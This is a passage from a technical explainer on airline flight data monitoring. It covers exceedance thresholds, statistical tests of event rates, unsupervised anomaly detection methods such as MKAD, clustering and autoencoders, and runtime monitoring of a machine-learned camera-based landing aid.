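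CASA also advises airlines to leave a margin between the procedure and the threshold. This keeps trivial deviations from being flagged and makes crews less likely to focus on avoiding events instead of following the procedure. Airbus recommends checking thresholds in simulators, on real flights or by comparison with other sources. But EASA found that many airlines still use the algorithms that came with their software, with little or no adaptation.

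### False and missed events

A threshold close to normal flying produces many false events. Data4Safety's experts tried setting the lower threshold for descent rate at 1,000 feet a minute for three seconds, but it produced so many false triggers that they raised it to 1,200 feet a minute for five seconds. An aircraft on a 3.5-degree path at a ground speed of 160 knots descends at about 990 feet a minute, so a little turbulence would take it past 1,000.

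The sampling rate limits how precisely the software can apply a minimum duration. If the aircraft records airspeed once a second and the software counts three consecutive samples above the threshold as three seconds, an exceedance lasting 2.5 seconds is equally likely to contain two samples or three. The software therefore reports half of these exceedances, although all are too short. If the airline requires four samples instead, the software misses half of the exceedances that last 3.5 seconds. At one sample every four seconds, a three-second criterion is meaningless because a single sample has to represent the whole event.

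Smoothing the data before the search removes spikes caused by noise, but it can also remove real events. Suppose an aircraft descends at 800 feet a minute, then at 1,700 for three one-second samples, then at 800 again. This meets Data4Safety's upper threshold of 1,500 for three seconds. If the software first replaces each sample with the average of the five samples centered on it, the peak becomes (3 × 1,700 + 2 × 800) / 5 = 1,340, which is below the upper threshold. The smoothed rate stays above 1,200 for only three samples, too short to meet the lower threshold, so the software misses an event that should have had the higher grade.

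A missing parameter can have similar effects. Data4Safety counts ground proximity warnings only in selected modes of the warning system, to avoid false triggers. According to EASA, some recordings show that a warning sounded but not which mode produced it, and the mode is difficult to reconstruct. An airline with such recordings has to accept the false triggers or stop counting the warnings.

### From detection to classification

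The software marks the hypothetical approach as unstable because the aircraft was flying at 165 knots when it was at 400 feet. It saves a snapshot of the relevant data, and an analyst opens the traces of airspeed, height, flap position and wind.

The analyst first checks the threshold. Some aircraft do not record Vref, so Data4Safety suggests estimating it from weight and flap position, or from weight and an assumed flap setting if the flap data are unusable. In this case the trace shows 40 degrees of flap, so the threshold was right. If the software had assumed 40 degrees but the crew had landed with 30, the true Vref would have been 148 knots and the threshold 168. The event at 400 feet would then have been false. The earlier speed event, which peaked at 169, would probably have been false too, because the speed probably stayed above 168 for less than three seconds. Only the descent rate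 event would have remained, and the approach would not have counted as unstable. The analyst then compares airspeed with ground speed and wind to check that the airspeed sensor was working.

EASA says operators validating an event should check for technical errors and also determine whether the event "genuinely reflects a deviation that is considered abnormal for the flight" in which it occurred. A descent at 1,220 feet a minute is normal for a flight on a 5.5-degree path, so an event triggered by it should fail validation even though the descent rate was recorded correctly. Airbus advises removing training flights from the database because they produce some kinds of event more often and would distort the statistics.

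Once the event is validated, somebody who knows the aircraft and the airport has to interpret it. The traces show that the crew started high and gained speed while regaining the path, but not whether air traffic control kept the aircraft high or whether the crew discussed abandoning the approach. The crew may supply those details in a report or a confidential conversation, preferably within days. But an airline can meet EASA's limits for processing and validation and still take 37 days from the landing to validate an event, and by then the pilots may have flown a hundred other approaches.

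The analyst also classifies the event. EASA uses the term "significant FDM event" for the most serious deviations from standard operating procedures and for circumstances that may affect the aircraft's airworthiness. Operators should validate these events first. EASA's helicopter examples include a high rate of descent below 500 feet and a "pull up" warning. By analogy, an airline could reasonably treat a fast approach at 400 feet as significant, at least if the crew went on to land.

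The severity level helps the analyst decide what to examine first, but EASA warns that it is not a risk level. A level 2B approach to a long, dry runway may be less dangerous than an approach to a short, wet runway in which no event was detected. The airline assesses the risk afterwards, considering weather, runway and other information that the algorithm did not use.

If an airline looked only for significant events, it would have very few to count. EASA therefore says that the core set of events should catch departures from normal practice as well as occurrences that require a report to the authority or an unscheduled inspection. Suppose reportable cases of one kind occur once in 20,000 flights and milder cases once in 500. In 8,000 flights, the airline should expect 0.4 reportable cases and 16 milder ones. If both rates double, it should expect 0.8 and 32. It would still have a 45% chance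 of seeing no reportable cases, but it would hardly miss the increase in milder ones.

### Measurements from every flight

An event algorithm discards most of the data it examines. If the threshold for touchdown distance is 900 metres from the start of the runway, touchdowns at 400 and 880 metres both produce no event. Airlines can still distinguish the two landings using measurements, which are values kept from every flight. UK CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring Based Precursors Project Part 1*, a British study of runway excursions, recommends measuring touchdown distance, the runway remaining after touchdown, and the height at which the approach was last outside the stability limits.

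Suppose touchdown distances at one runway follow a normal distribution with a mean of 450 metres and a standard deviation of 100 metres. A landing beyond 900 metres is more than 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the airline should expect 0.03 of them in 8,000 landings. If crews start to land 50 metres farther along on average, the expected number rises to 0.25. The airline would still see no landing beyond 900 metres in more than three out of four sets of 8,000 landings.

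The change shows up much sooner in the measurements. With 200 landings before the change and 200 after it, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 100 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 10 metres. A shift of 50 metres is five standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in a million comparisons. Real touchdown distances don't follow a normal curve exactly, so the expected numbers of events are only rough, but the comparison of averages depends little on the shape of the curve. It does require similar landing conditions in both periods. If the airline moves flights to a longer runway, crews may touch down farther along because they have more room.

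Coarse sampling is also less of a problem for measurements than for events. In EASA's example, an aircraft that records the compression of its landing gear every four seconds covers about 310 metres between samples at 150 knots. If the software takes the first compressed sample as the touchdown, a touchdown at 700 metres can be placed as far along as 1,010 metres, and it has a 35% chance of producing a false event at the 900-metre threshold. The average over many landings will also be about 155 metres too long, but the error will be the same in both periods being compared, so a change between them remains visible.

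With stored measurements, an airline can also apply a new threshold to past flights. If it decides that 800 metres is a better limit than 900, it can immediately count past landings beyond 800. EOFDM's definition of an event includes those found by applying conditions to a measurement in this way. In *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA)*, Dillman, Wilt and colleagues (2015) question whether total exceedances are sufficient on their own and compare them with systems that measure degrees of performance. The touchdown example suggests that an airline needs both exceedance counts and measures of degree, since averages can hide a landing that almost ran off the runway.

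### When has an event rate really risen?

An airline with nine aircraft, each flying five times a day, makes about 8,000 flights in six months. Suppose it monitors 8,000 flights in each of two consecutive half-years and validates 12 cases of excess speed below 500 feet in the first and 22 in the second. The rate per 1,000 flights rises from 12 / 8 = 1.5 to 22 / 8 = 2.75, an increase of 83%.

If the events are independent and the underlying rate is constant within each period, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly n events is λⁿ × e^(−λ) / n!. An exact 95% interval for λ runs from the value at which a count as high as the one observed has a probability of 2.5% to the value at which a count as low has that probability. For 12 events the limits are 6.20 and 20.96, and for 22 events they are 13.79 and 33.31. Dividing by 8 gives the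 rates:

| Period | Events | Rate per 1,000 flights | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8,000 flights | 12 | 1.50 | 0.78 to 2.62 |
| Next 8,000 flights | 22 | 2.75 | 1.72 to 4.16 |

The intervals overlap, but the rates could still differ, so the analyst should test the difference directly. If the rate did not change, each of the 34 events was equally likely to fall in either period, and the probability of 12 or fewer falling in a given period is 0.061. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.12.

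If the rate had not changed, a split at least this uneven would therefore occur in about one comparison out of eight. The analyst has too little evidence to report either that the rate has risen or that it has stayed the same. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.9 to about 4, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a fourfold deterioration.

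The first period's rate of 1.5 per 1,000 flights is an estimate from 12 events, and treating it as the airline's known normal rate overstates the evidence for an increase. With exactly 12 events expected, the chance of seeing 22 or more is only 0.6%, but this calculation ignores the uncertainty in the estimate. Even if the airline waits and finds another 22 events in the following 8,000 flights, comparing 44 in 16,000 with 12 in 8,000 still gives a p-value of about 0.07.

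A longer baseline is more useful, and the airline may already have one. EASA wants airlines to keep at least 80% of their flight data for two years, partly so that they can test new event definitions and account for seasonal variation. Suppose the analyst runs the same algorithm on the 24,000 flights before the latest period and finds 36 events, again 1.5 per 1,000. Comparing these with the latest 22 events gives a p-value of about 0.04. The longer baseline also includes an earlier summer, so the analyst can check whether the increase is seasonal.

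Even a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence if the airline monitors many kinds of event. With 50 independent kinds, it should expect about two results this low in each round of comparisons when nothing has changed. The details of the 22 events may be more informative than the p-value. If nine of them occurred at one airport after a new arrival procedure was introduced, they are probably not independent, and the Poisson calculation no longer applies. The analyst would have a specific cause to investigate, and could examine speed measurements from all approaches to that airport without waiting for more events.

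Rates also depend on the definition of the event. If the airline lowered its threshold from Vref plus 20 knots to Vref plus 15 between the two periods, the rates could not be compared until the analyst reprocessed the earlier flights at the new threshold. EASA declined a request to add target rates to its conditions for FDM partly for this reason and partly because small operators fly too little to estimate rates reliably. EASA now asks for rates and trends only where there are enough flights.

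### What nobody has defined

Suppose a fault in the automatic throttle makes an aircraft's thrust swing up and down every few seconds throughout an approach. N1 never stays below its threshold for 10 seconds, the airspeed remains within 20 knots of Vref, and the aircraft stays on the glideslope. No event triggers, although an engineer who saw the trace would notice the swings at once. The software will not detect the swings until somebody reports the problem and the airline writes an algorithm for oscillating thrust, which it can then also use to find earlier cases in its stored data.

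Oehling and Barry, in *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring*, describe exceedance detection as "conceptually unable to detect novel occurrences" for which no filter exists. Adding event definitions lets a program detect more kinds of occurrence, but it also adds work. If each definition produces one false event per 100 flights, a fleet making 3,000 flights a month gets 30 false events a month from each definition. With 50 definitions, a team of one or two people has 1,500 false events to reject each month.

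An airline could use the same algorithm to find every approach on which the landing aid's estimate differs from the independent position by more than 10 metres for two seconds. Before it could set a threshold for images unlike any in the training data, someone would have to find a way to express that difference as a number.

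## Finding unusual flights without preset thresholds

An aircraft whose thrust swings up and down throughout an approach may cross no threshold, but its recording still looks different from thousands of others. Statistical methods can find such a flight without anyone defining oscillating thrust beforehand. An analyst chooses a phase of flight and a list of parameters, the software scores every flight by how far it departs from the rest, and the analyst examines the flights with the highest scores.

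The earliest software for finding unusual flights without preset thresholds, from about 2000, summarised each parameter's trace with four coefficients and scored a flight by its distance from the average flight. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data*, Li (2013) objected that four coefficients lose much of the detail in a trace, and that distance from the average makes sense only if there is a single normal way to fly.

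### Comparing flights in pairs

Researchers at NASA developed multiple kernel anomaly detection (MKAD), which calculates a similarity between pairs of flights. A function that does this is called a kernel. MKAD uses one kernel for the order in which switches and levers move and another for continuous traces such as airspeed. For flights x and y, the combined similarity is

k(x, y) = η × K_d(x, y) + (1 − η) × K_c(x, y),

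where K_d compares the sequences, K_c compares the traces, and η is a weight, normally 0.5.

To calculate K_d, the software finds the longest series of actions that occur in the same order in both flights, ignoring any others in between, and divides its length by the square root of the product of the two sequence lengths. If one crew selects flaps 1, gear down, flaps 2 and full flaps, and another does the same but lowers the gear first, the longest common series is the three flap settings, and K_d is 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75. For K_c, the software cuts each trace into short stretches, replaces the average of each stretch with one of ten letters ordered from low to high, and compares the resulting strings in the same way. If K_c is 0.95, the two flights have a similarity of 0.85.

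A one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary around normal examples, turns the similarities into a score:

s(x) = Σ αᵢ × k(xᵢ, x) − ρ.

The xᵢ are reference flights that the algorithm selects during training, the αᵢ are their weights, and ρ is a fitted constant. If the score is negative, the flight is too unlike the reference flights, and the software flags it.

In *Multiple Kernel Learning for Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection* (2010), Das, Matthews and colleagues applied MKAD to a year of landings on one runway by a US regional carrier's narrow-body jets. After they removed bad recordings, about 2,500 flights remained. MKAD flagged 227 of them, 19 for their switch sequences, 94 for their continuous traces and 114 for both. An expert found many of these operationally significant, but most were merely rare. The significant ones included a landing the crew abandoned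 and an approach that dipped below the glideslope before recovering.

The researchers did not report exactly what share of the flights were significant or compare MKAD with exceedance detection. The 227 flagged flights are about 9% of the total, and the researchers had set the algorithm to leave up to 10% of its training flights outside the boundary, so the number flagged probably depends more on that setting than on anything about the airline.

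### Grouping flights by pattern

MKAD assumes that all normal flights resemble one another. Li's method, ClusterAD-Flight, allows for several normal patterns, which may arise from different procedures or instructions from air traffic control. The software aligns all approaches at touchdown, samples every parameter at fixed distances before it, and joins each flight's values into a single list, or vector. In an early test on 365 Boeing 777 flights, each landing vector had 6,279 numbers. Li used principal component analysis, which replaces correlated numbers with a smaller set of uncorrelated combinations, to reduce them to 95 while keeping 90% of the variation.

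The software then measures the distance between flights x and y,

d(x, y) = √ Σ (xⱼ − yⱼ)²,

and looks for crowded regions. If at least MinPts flights, counting the flight itself, lie within a distance ε of a flight, they form the core of a cluster, and the cluster grows as long as it finds equally crowded neighbours. Flights that end up in no cluster are outliers. Li adjusted ε until a chosen share of flights, such as 1%, fell outside the clusters.

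A toy set of eight approaches shows how this works. At three nautical miles from touchdown, the software records the speed above Vref in knots and the engine speed N1 in percent. It treats one knot as equal to one percentage point. Four crews have already slowed down and are carrying thrust: (10, 54), (12, 55), (11, 52) and (9, 53). The other four are still slowing down with little thrust: (30, 36), (32, 35), (31, 38) and (29, 37). With ε = 4 and MinPts = 4, each group forms a cluster, because approaches in the same group are at most about 3.6 apart.

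A ninth aircraft arrives at (31, 54). Its speed is normal for the second group and its thrust is normal for the first, so separate limits on speed and thrust would flag it only if they also flagged ordinary flights. But the software marks it as an outlier because its nearest neighbour is 16 away. An analyst would then have to find out why such a fast aircraft was using so much thrust.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data*, addressed a practical problem: airlines receive new data all the time, and regrouping every flight each month takes a lot of memory and computing time. They describe the normal patterns with a Gaussian mixture,

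p(x) = Σ ωᵢ × g(x | μᵢ, Sᵢ),

where pattern i has a weight ωᵢ, a centre μᵢ and a spread Sᵢ, and g is the bell-shaped normal density. The software flags a flight if ln p(x) is at or below a threshold r. The airline sets r indirectly by choosing what share of past flights should fall below it, and the researchers suggest basing that choice on how many flights its staff can review.

When new flights arrive, the software moves each centre towards them:

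new μᵢ = (1 − w) × old μᵢ + w × (average of the new flights in pattern i).

The weight w is the new flights' share of all flights in the pattern. If a pattern of 4,000 flights centred on 10 knots above Vref gains 1,000 flights averaging 15 knots, w is 0.2 and the centre moves to 11. Updating the centre can hide a gradual drift, just as repeatedly recalculating a percentile threshold can, so the airline should save the old centres and check how far the pattern has moved from them.

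Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the take-offs of 10,674 Boeing 777 flights from one international airline. Each update took about half a second or less, compared with more than 30 seconds for regrouping all the flights. They set the share of outliers at 0.1% and obtained 14 outliers. Five aircraft had used high power for their light weight and climbed unusually fast, and two had climbed unusually slowly. Three had implausible angles of attack, possibly because of a faulty sensor or recording. The other four had unusual flap settings or timing. They compared the results with ordinary clustering but not with exceedances, and left expert review to later work. The test therefore does not show how many of the 14 mattered for safety.

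An expert from the airline also noticed a potential problem in the ordinary take-offs. In two of the three common patterns, the pitch angle peaked twice, which suggested that crews tended to raise the nose in two steps. Describing the clusters can reveal habits that most crews share, which a list of outliers would miss.

### Rebuilding a flight from a short summary

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The encoder E reduces the thousands of values from a flight to a short code, and the decoder D calculates the values back from the code. Training on mostly ordinary flights minimises the reconstruction error,

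e(x) = Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², where x̂ = D(E(x)).

The code is too small to hold every detail, so the network keeps what ordinary flights have in common. It reconstructs a flight that doesn't fit these patterns with a large error, which serves as the flight's anomaly score.

The simplest autoencoder for the toy set would compress speed and thrust into one number and could rebuild only points on a straight line. The line that best fits the eight ordinary approaches runs through the centres of the two groups, and no ordinary approach is more than about 2.1 from it. The table compares the two methods on the ninth approach and two further ones. The last column is the square root of e(x).

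| Approach | Speed above Vref (kt) | N1 (%) | Distance to nearest ordinary approach | Distance to its reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with high thrust | 31 | 54 | 16.0 | 13.7 |
| Between the two groups | 20 | 45 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| Very fast, near idle | 50 | 20 | 23.4 | 0.1 |

Clustering marks all three as outliers, whereas the autoencoder flags only the first. It misses the aircraft that is 50 knots too fast, probably the most dangerous of the three, because that aircraft's speed and thrust still follow the usual relationship. A simple speed threshold would catch it. Real autoencoders can learn curved relationships and may behave differently far from their training data, but in general a small error means only that the network could reconstruct the flight, not that the flight was ordinary.

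Researchers are still refining these networks. *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026) uses a variational autoencoder, which assigns each flight a range of possible codes instead of a single one. Its test data are airliner approaches labelled as normal or as having an anomaly in speed, path or flap deployment. The researchers train the network without the labels, so they can use them afterwards to count hits and false alarms. Experts had already named these kinds of deviation, so a good result would show that the network can rediscover known problems, but would be much weaker evidence that it can find unknown ones. Another recent benchmark, *Pneuma* (2026), has 71,451 flights but concerns maintenance faults, not flying.

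### Comparison with exceedance detection

Working with NASA, Li compared ClusterAD-Flight and MKAD with an airline's standard exceedance detection on 25,519 Airbus A320 approaches to one European airport. The exceedance software had found at least one level 3 event, the highest severity, on 729 flights. Li set the two statistical methods to flag roughly the most unusual 1% of flights, then the most unusual 10%.

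| Method | Flagged at 1% | Of these, with a level 3 event | Flagged at 10% | Of these, with a level 3 event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKAD | 203 | 12 | 2,483 | 86 |
| ClusterAD-Flight | 277 | 39 | 2,539 | 220 |

A random sample of 2,483 flights would have included about 71 with a level 3 event, so MKAD's 86 is only slightly better than chance. ClusterAD-Flight did about three times as well as chance. Li's second method, ClusterAD-Data Sample, compares individual moments instead of whole approaches and detected about 70% of the level 3 flights at the 10% setting. An airline that replaced its thresholds with even this method would have missed about three in ten of its most severe known events while reviewing a tenth of its flights.

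Whole-flight methods miss these events partly because a brief deviation adds little to the total distance between flights. For example, an approach might be represented by a vector of 2,000 numbers, each scaled to a standard deviation of one. If the numbers vary independently, the squared distance between two ordinary flights averages about 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 126. A deviation of five standard deviations in three samples adds only 75. An exceedance algorithm that checks the affected parameter alone would find the deviation easily. Whole-flight methods can also miss an event because they leave out the relevant parameter. One flight that both statistical methods missed had a level 3 event for pitch rate at landing, and pitch rate was not among the parameters they used.

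The statistical methods also found problems that the exceedance software had missed or underrated. Both methods flagged an approach that was too fast, with unstable thrust and speed, for which the exceedance software had reported only events of the lowest severity. A NASA expert thought that the crew should ideally have abandoned the approach, and that such a profile could precede an overrun on a shorter runway.

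MKAD alone flagged an automatic landing in fog, with visibility of a tenth of a mile, in which the crew used one autopilot instead of the two the procedure calls for. The second autopilot allows the landing to continue if one fails. Only two flights in the whole set had used a single autopilot this way. The exceedance software had reported the aircraft's low speed at touchdown and questionable flap setting but had no event for the missing autopilot. Such cases are a good reason to run statistical methods alongside exceedance detection, though a few selected examples cannot show how often these methods find something useful.

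### Rare but harmless

In about 1% of the flights in the regional carrier's data, the crew lowered the landing gear before selecting the first flap setting. MKAD flagged one of these flights, but the expert saw nothing wrong with it because lowering the gear early is an acceptable way to slow down. The software can measure how rare an action is but has no information about whether the action is dangerous.

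Li examined this gap with four airline pilots with FDM experience. The two ClusterAD methods had flagged 88 of 10,528 A320 approaches, and Li chose 16 to represent the different patterns among them. All four pilots considered some of the 16 hazardous, including a fast approach with flaps extended late and the engines at idle until shortly before landing. They all considered others normal. The software had flagged one approach because the air pressure was high on a cold day. One pilot praised another flagged approach as a good way to save fuel and reduce noise. Because Li selected the 16 by type, the pilots' judgments can't be used to estimate what share of the 88 was hazardous.

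The pilots often disagreed about whether a flight was abnormal. Li measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.38 for flights that both methods flagged and 0.04 for flights that only ClusterAD-Data Sample flagged. The pilots saw the same flight in different displays, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, an airline should not treat one reviewer's opinion of a borderline flight as the truth.

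Sometimes the explanation for an unusual flight is not in the aircraft's own data. Olive and Bieber (2019), in *Quantitative Assessments of Runway Excursion Precursors using Mode S data*, searched 1,398 approaches to Toulouse for unusual ground tracks, using signals that aircraft transmit to air traffic control. One aircraft had lined up with the left runway and then, late in the approach, moved across to the right one. Signals from other traffic, which the landing aircraft's own recording would not include, showed that a departing aircraft had just cleared the right runway, and landing there shortens the taxi to the terminal.

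NASA researchers have estimated that usually less than 1% of the hundreds or thousands of statistical anomalies on such a list are operationally relevant. Early in Li's project, an expert needed at least 30 minutes on average to review one flight's 51 plots. At that pace, and with one relevant flight per 100 flagged, an airline would spend 50 hours of expert time on each relevant flight. An airline making 3,000 flights a month and flagging 1% of them would review 30 a month and find a relevant one about every three months. If it flagged 5%, it would find one about every three weeks, but the reviews would take 75 hours a month, roughly half of one analyst's working time. Li developed a coloured chart showing which parameters were unusual and when, and the four pilots found that it made reviews easier and quicker.

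### Ranking flags and learning from reviews

An airline can use limited review time better by starting with the highest-scoring flights. In Li's comparison, 2.9% of all flights had a level 3 event, but the share was 8.7% among the 10% that ClusterAD-Flight ranked most unusual and 14% among the top 1%. These figures cover only known kinds of event, so they are indirect evidence about the unknown problems the method is meant to find.

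The software can also learn from the reviewers. *Active Learning with Rationales for Identifying Operationally Significant Anomalies in Aviation*, by Sharma, Das and colleagues, combines active learning with rationales, which are the experts' reasons for their decisions. In active learning, the software selects the flight whose review would most improve its ability to separate significant anomalies from uninteresting ones. An expert reviews that flight and gives a rationale, the software updates its classifier, and the cycle repeats until the time for reviews runs out or the classifier is good enough. A rationale such as "too fast below 1,000 feet" gives the software much more information than the label "significant" alone, because hundreds of other features of the flight might have explained the decision.

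A later NASA project using this approach reported up to 75% less review time for the same performance, and found that the classifier also worked on other data sets of the same kind. At best, that time saving would cut the 50 hours per relevant flight to about 12.5. Mural, Gn and Bhola (2024), in *Active Learning in Flight Anomaly Detection*, also used active learning because pilots try to avoid anomalies, so randomly chosen training flights contain very few examples of them.

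A classifier trained on past reviews, however, favours flights like those that experts have already found significant. It may give a low rank to a new kind of hazard, which is what the airline wanted the statistical search to find. If reviewers have dismissed dozens of unusual automatic landings, the classifier could easily push the one flown on a single autopilot down the list. An airline with time for 30 reviews a month could let the classifier choose 20 and take the other 10 from the top of the original ranking. Once a reviewer has recognised a landing in fog on one autopilot as a hazard, the airline can use an ordinary event definition to find later ones.

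## Detecting anomalous inputs and outputs of a learned function

The landing aid can fail on an approach that the crew flies perfectly, and no check of speed or descent rate will detect the failure. The camera may deliver an image unlike any in the training data, or the aid may estimate the wrong position, and either can happen without the other. For example, the network might estimate the position correctly from an unfamiliar image of a runway half covered in snow, but make an error on an ordinary image of a dry runway at noon. An airline that monitors the aid therefore needs events for both its inputs and its outputs.

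### Five event types

The table defines five events. In the formulas, c is a measured condition with limits L and U, and z is a list of numbers describing an image, with mean m and covariance matrix S in the training data. The aid estimates the position as y and reports a standard error σ for it. An independent source gives position r with standard error σᵣ, and q is the position on a trajectory that analysts reconstruct after the flight. T, σ₀, k and E are thresholds. As with ordinary exceedances, an event's criterion must be met for a minimum time.

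| Event | Formula | Data needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition outside the ODD range | c < L or c > U | Weather, sun angle, descent angle, runway | Conditions and combinations that nobody listed |
| High out-of-distribution score | √((z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)) > T | Images or features, training statistics | Anything that z does not capture |
| Low confidence | σ > σ₀ | The aid's own standard error | Confident errors |
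| Disagreement with an independent source | Difference between y and r > k × √(σ² + σᵣ²) | A second position | Errors common to both sources |
| Error found after the flight | Difference between y and q > E | Recordings of the whole flight, runway survey | Flights without data |

Four objectives in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper match the events that software can detect in flight. Under EXP-04, the system should indicate its confidence in its output, and under EXP-07 it should monitor whether that confidence stays within specified limits. Under EXP-05, it should monitor its inputs, which covers both the range check and the out-of-distribution score. Under EXP-06, it should monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance, most directly by comparing them with a second position. The error found after the flight belongs to continuous safety assessment and objective SA-03, under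 which the applicant sets metrics and thresholds for service.

Objective EXP-05 refers to the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. A monitor can check whether a single image is within range, but detecting a change in the distribution, such as wet runways becoming more common, requires data from many flights.

### Checking conditions and images

Range checks are simple when a condition is a single number. The airline can calculate the sun's height from the time and position, derive the descent angle from ordinary flight data, and take visibility from airport weather reports. EASA's definition of the ODD also allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. For example, a manufacturer could permit low sun only on dry runways. The software would report an approach to a wet runway in low sun, even though each condition is acceptable alone.

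Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tested such checks in flight. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flying a drone with a downward-facing camera over an airfield. A neural network searched the images for people on an air taxi landing site, with mannequins standing in for the people. The operational design domain (ODD) allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera tilts up to 10 degrees.

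The team collected 6,993 images on 12 flights and labelled a random 587 of them by hand. Across all the labelled images, the network's precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 0.74. Its recall, the share of mannequins that it found, was 0.51. Among images within the ODD limits, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87. Six of the 12 flights broke the limits on purpose, one by flying at 80 metres and two by tilting the camera 45 degrees, so the size of the gain depends partly on how extreme those flights were. Airline flights would leave the ODD far less often, so excluding the images taken outside it would change the averages much less.

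For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres a second with the camera pointing straight down, so height, speed and tilt were within limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy, a stand-in for contrast, were also similar to those on other flights. But edges occupied at most 0.01 of the image with the tape on, compared with at least 0.1 in the images used for comparison. The separation is clear, but it comes from one flight with one severe kind of blur. A camera window that clouds over slowly would pass through the values in between.

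The out-of-distribution score in the table, called the Mahalanobis distance, combines several such measures and takes account of how they normally vary together. Torens and colleagues use it too. As an illustration, let contrast and edge content have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images, and let u and v be their distances from average in standard deviations. The score is then

√((u² − 1.6uv + v²) / 0.36).

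An image with contrast and edge content both two standard deviations above average scores 2.1. A blurred picture of a scene with bright and dark areas might have contrast two standard deviations above average and edge content two below, which gives a score of 6.3. If the measures follow a normal distribution, one training image in 1,000 scores above 3.7, so a threshold of 3.7 would flag the blurred image and pass the sharp one. Separate limits of three standard deviations on each measure would pass both.

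Torens and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off. A stricter threshold removes more images on which the network would do badly, but it also makes the function unavailable more often. An airline analysing flights on the ground can use a stricter threshold than the on-board monitor, since an extra flag takes some of an analyst's time but does not take the function away from a pilot.

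For images, Issue 2 mentions the out-of-distribution discriminator from EASA's 2020 report with Daedalean as something applicants could consider. This separate algorithm judges whether an image resembles the training data. Researchers have since proposed many other scores, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) brings monitoring approaches into a common framework and applies it to vision-based landing. The result depends on what the score measures. The bank of snow described earlier may not register in the network's features, and it hardly changes the brightness, contrast or edge content of the whole image, so a score based on any of these could miss it.

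### Checking the estimates

The aid's confidence is useful only if it is calibrated. When the aid reports a standard error of 2 metres, and its errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of those estimates should be within 4 metres of the truth. If only 80% are, the aid is overconfident, and a limit on the reported standard error will let through errors it should have stopped. An analyst who has an independent measurement of the aircraft's position on each approach can check the calibration every month.

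EASA distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the data such as sensor noise, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the data or in the description of the ODD. A network trained on hazy images can learn to report a larger standard error in haze. It cannot learn this for conditions missing from its training images, so its confidence is least reliable where the airline most needs a warning. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) found that its error model was well calibrated on landing images and attributed this partly to the constrained geometry of approaches and their limited variation in appearance. This result is encouraging for ordinary approaches but is weak evidence about unusual ones.

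Software can also check whether different parts of one image agree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates several known points of the runway in the image and estimates a standard error for each. The system calculates the aircraft's position from these points and then applies a test adapted from satellite navigation, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). In its basic form, the test calculates where the points should appear from the estimated position and adds up the discrepancies:

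R = Σ (discrepancy / standard error)².

Four runway corners provide eight image coordinates. If the aircraft's attitude is already known, three coordinates are enough to determine its position, leaving five to check the result. R would then exceed 20.5 by chance in about one in 1,000 images. A larger value suggests that at least one corner is wrong, and the system can reject the estimate.

The model was more accurate than the baseline networks, and its uncertainties were well calibrated and smaller than one pixel. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a pixel covers about 1.1 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres, which would be precise enough for the landing aid. The tests used a dataset of runway images, so an airline would still have to find out how often the check catches real faults in service. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) uses another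 idea from satellite navigation, the protection level, which is a distance that the position error should exceed only with a specified, very small probability. This is more useful to a pilot or an autopilot than a standard error alone.

Comparing the aid's position with one from satellite navigation is a more direct test. If the aid has a standard error of 3 metres, satellite navigation has one of 2 metres, and the errors are independent, the difference between the two positions has a standard error of √(9 + 4) = 3.6 metres. With k = 3, the software reports an event when the positions differ by at least 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 metres. A steady error of 5 metres will rarely trigger a report.

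Analysts can estimate the aircraft's position more accurately after the flight. In the air, a navigation system can use only the measurements made so far, but on the ground, software can process the recording forwards and backwards and combine the results. If each direction gives an independent estimate with a standard error of 2 metres, the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.4 metres. Analysts can then average the aid's error over many approaches to the same runway. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 metres from one approach to the next, the average over 100 independent approaches has a standard error of 0.3 metres, which is small enough for analysts to detect a steady bias of 1 metre.

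### False alarms

Software that examines every frame has many chances to be wrong. Take an airline with 50 aircraft, each making 4 flights a day. The aid processes 600 frames on each approach, and 0.1% of ordinary frames exceed the out-of-distribution threshold. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on an ordinary approach would be

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ = 0.45.

The software would flag about 90 of the day's 200 approaches. If a real anomaly occurs on one approach in 2,000 and the software detects 80% of such anomalies, about one in every 1,100 flagged approaches would contain a real anomaly.

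It is better to set the threshold for whole flights. At one false alarm in 500 flights, the airline would have two every five days. If the detection rate stayed at 80%, about one flag in six would be real. The higher threshold will probably lower the detection rate, but even at 40%, one flag in eleven would be real.

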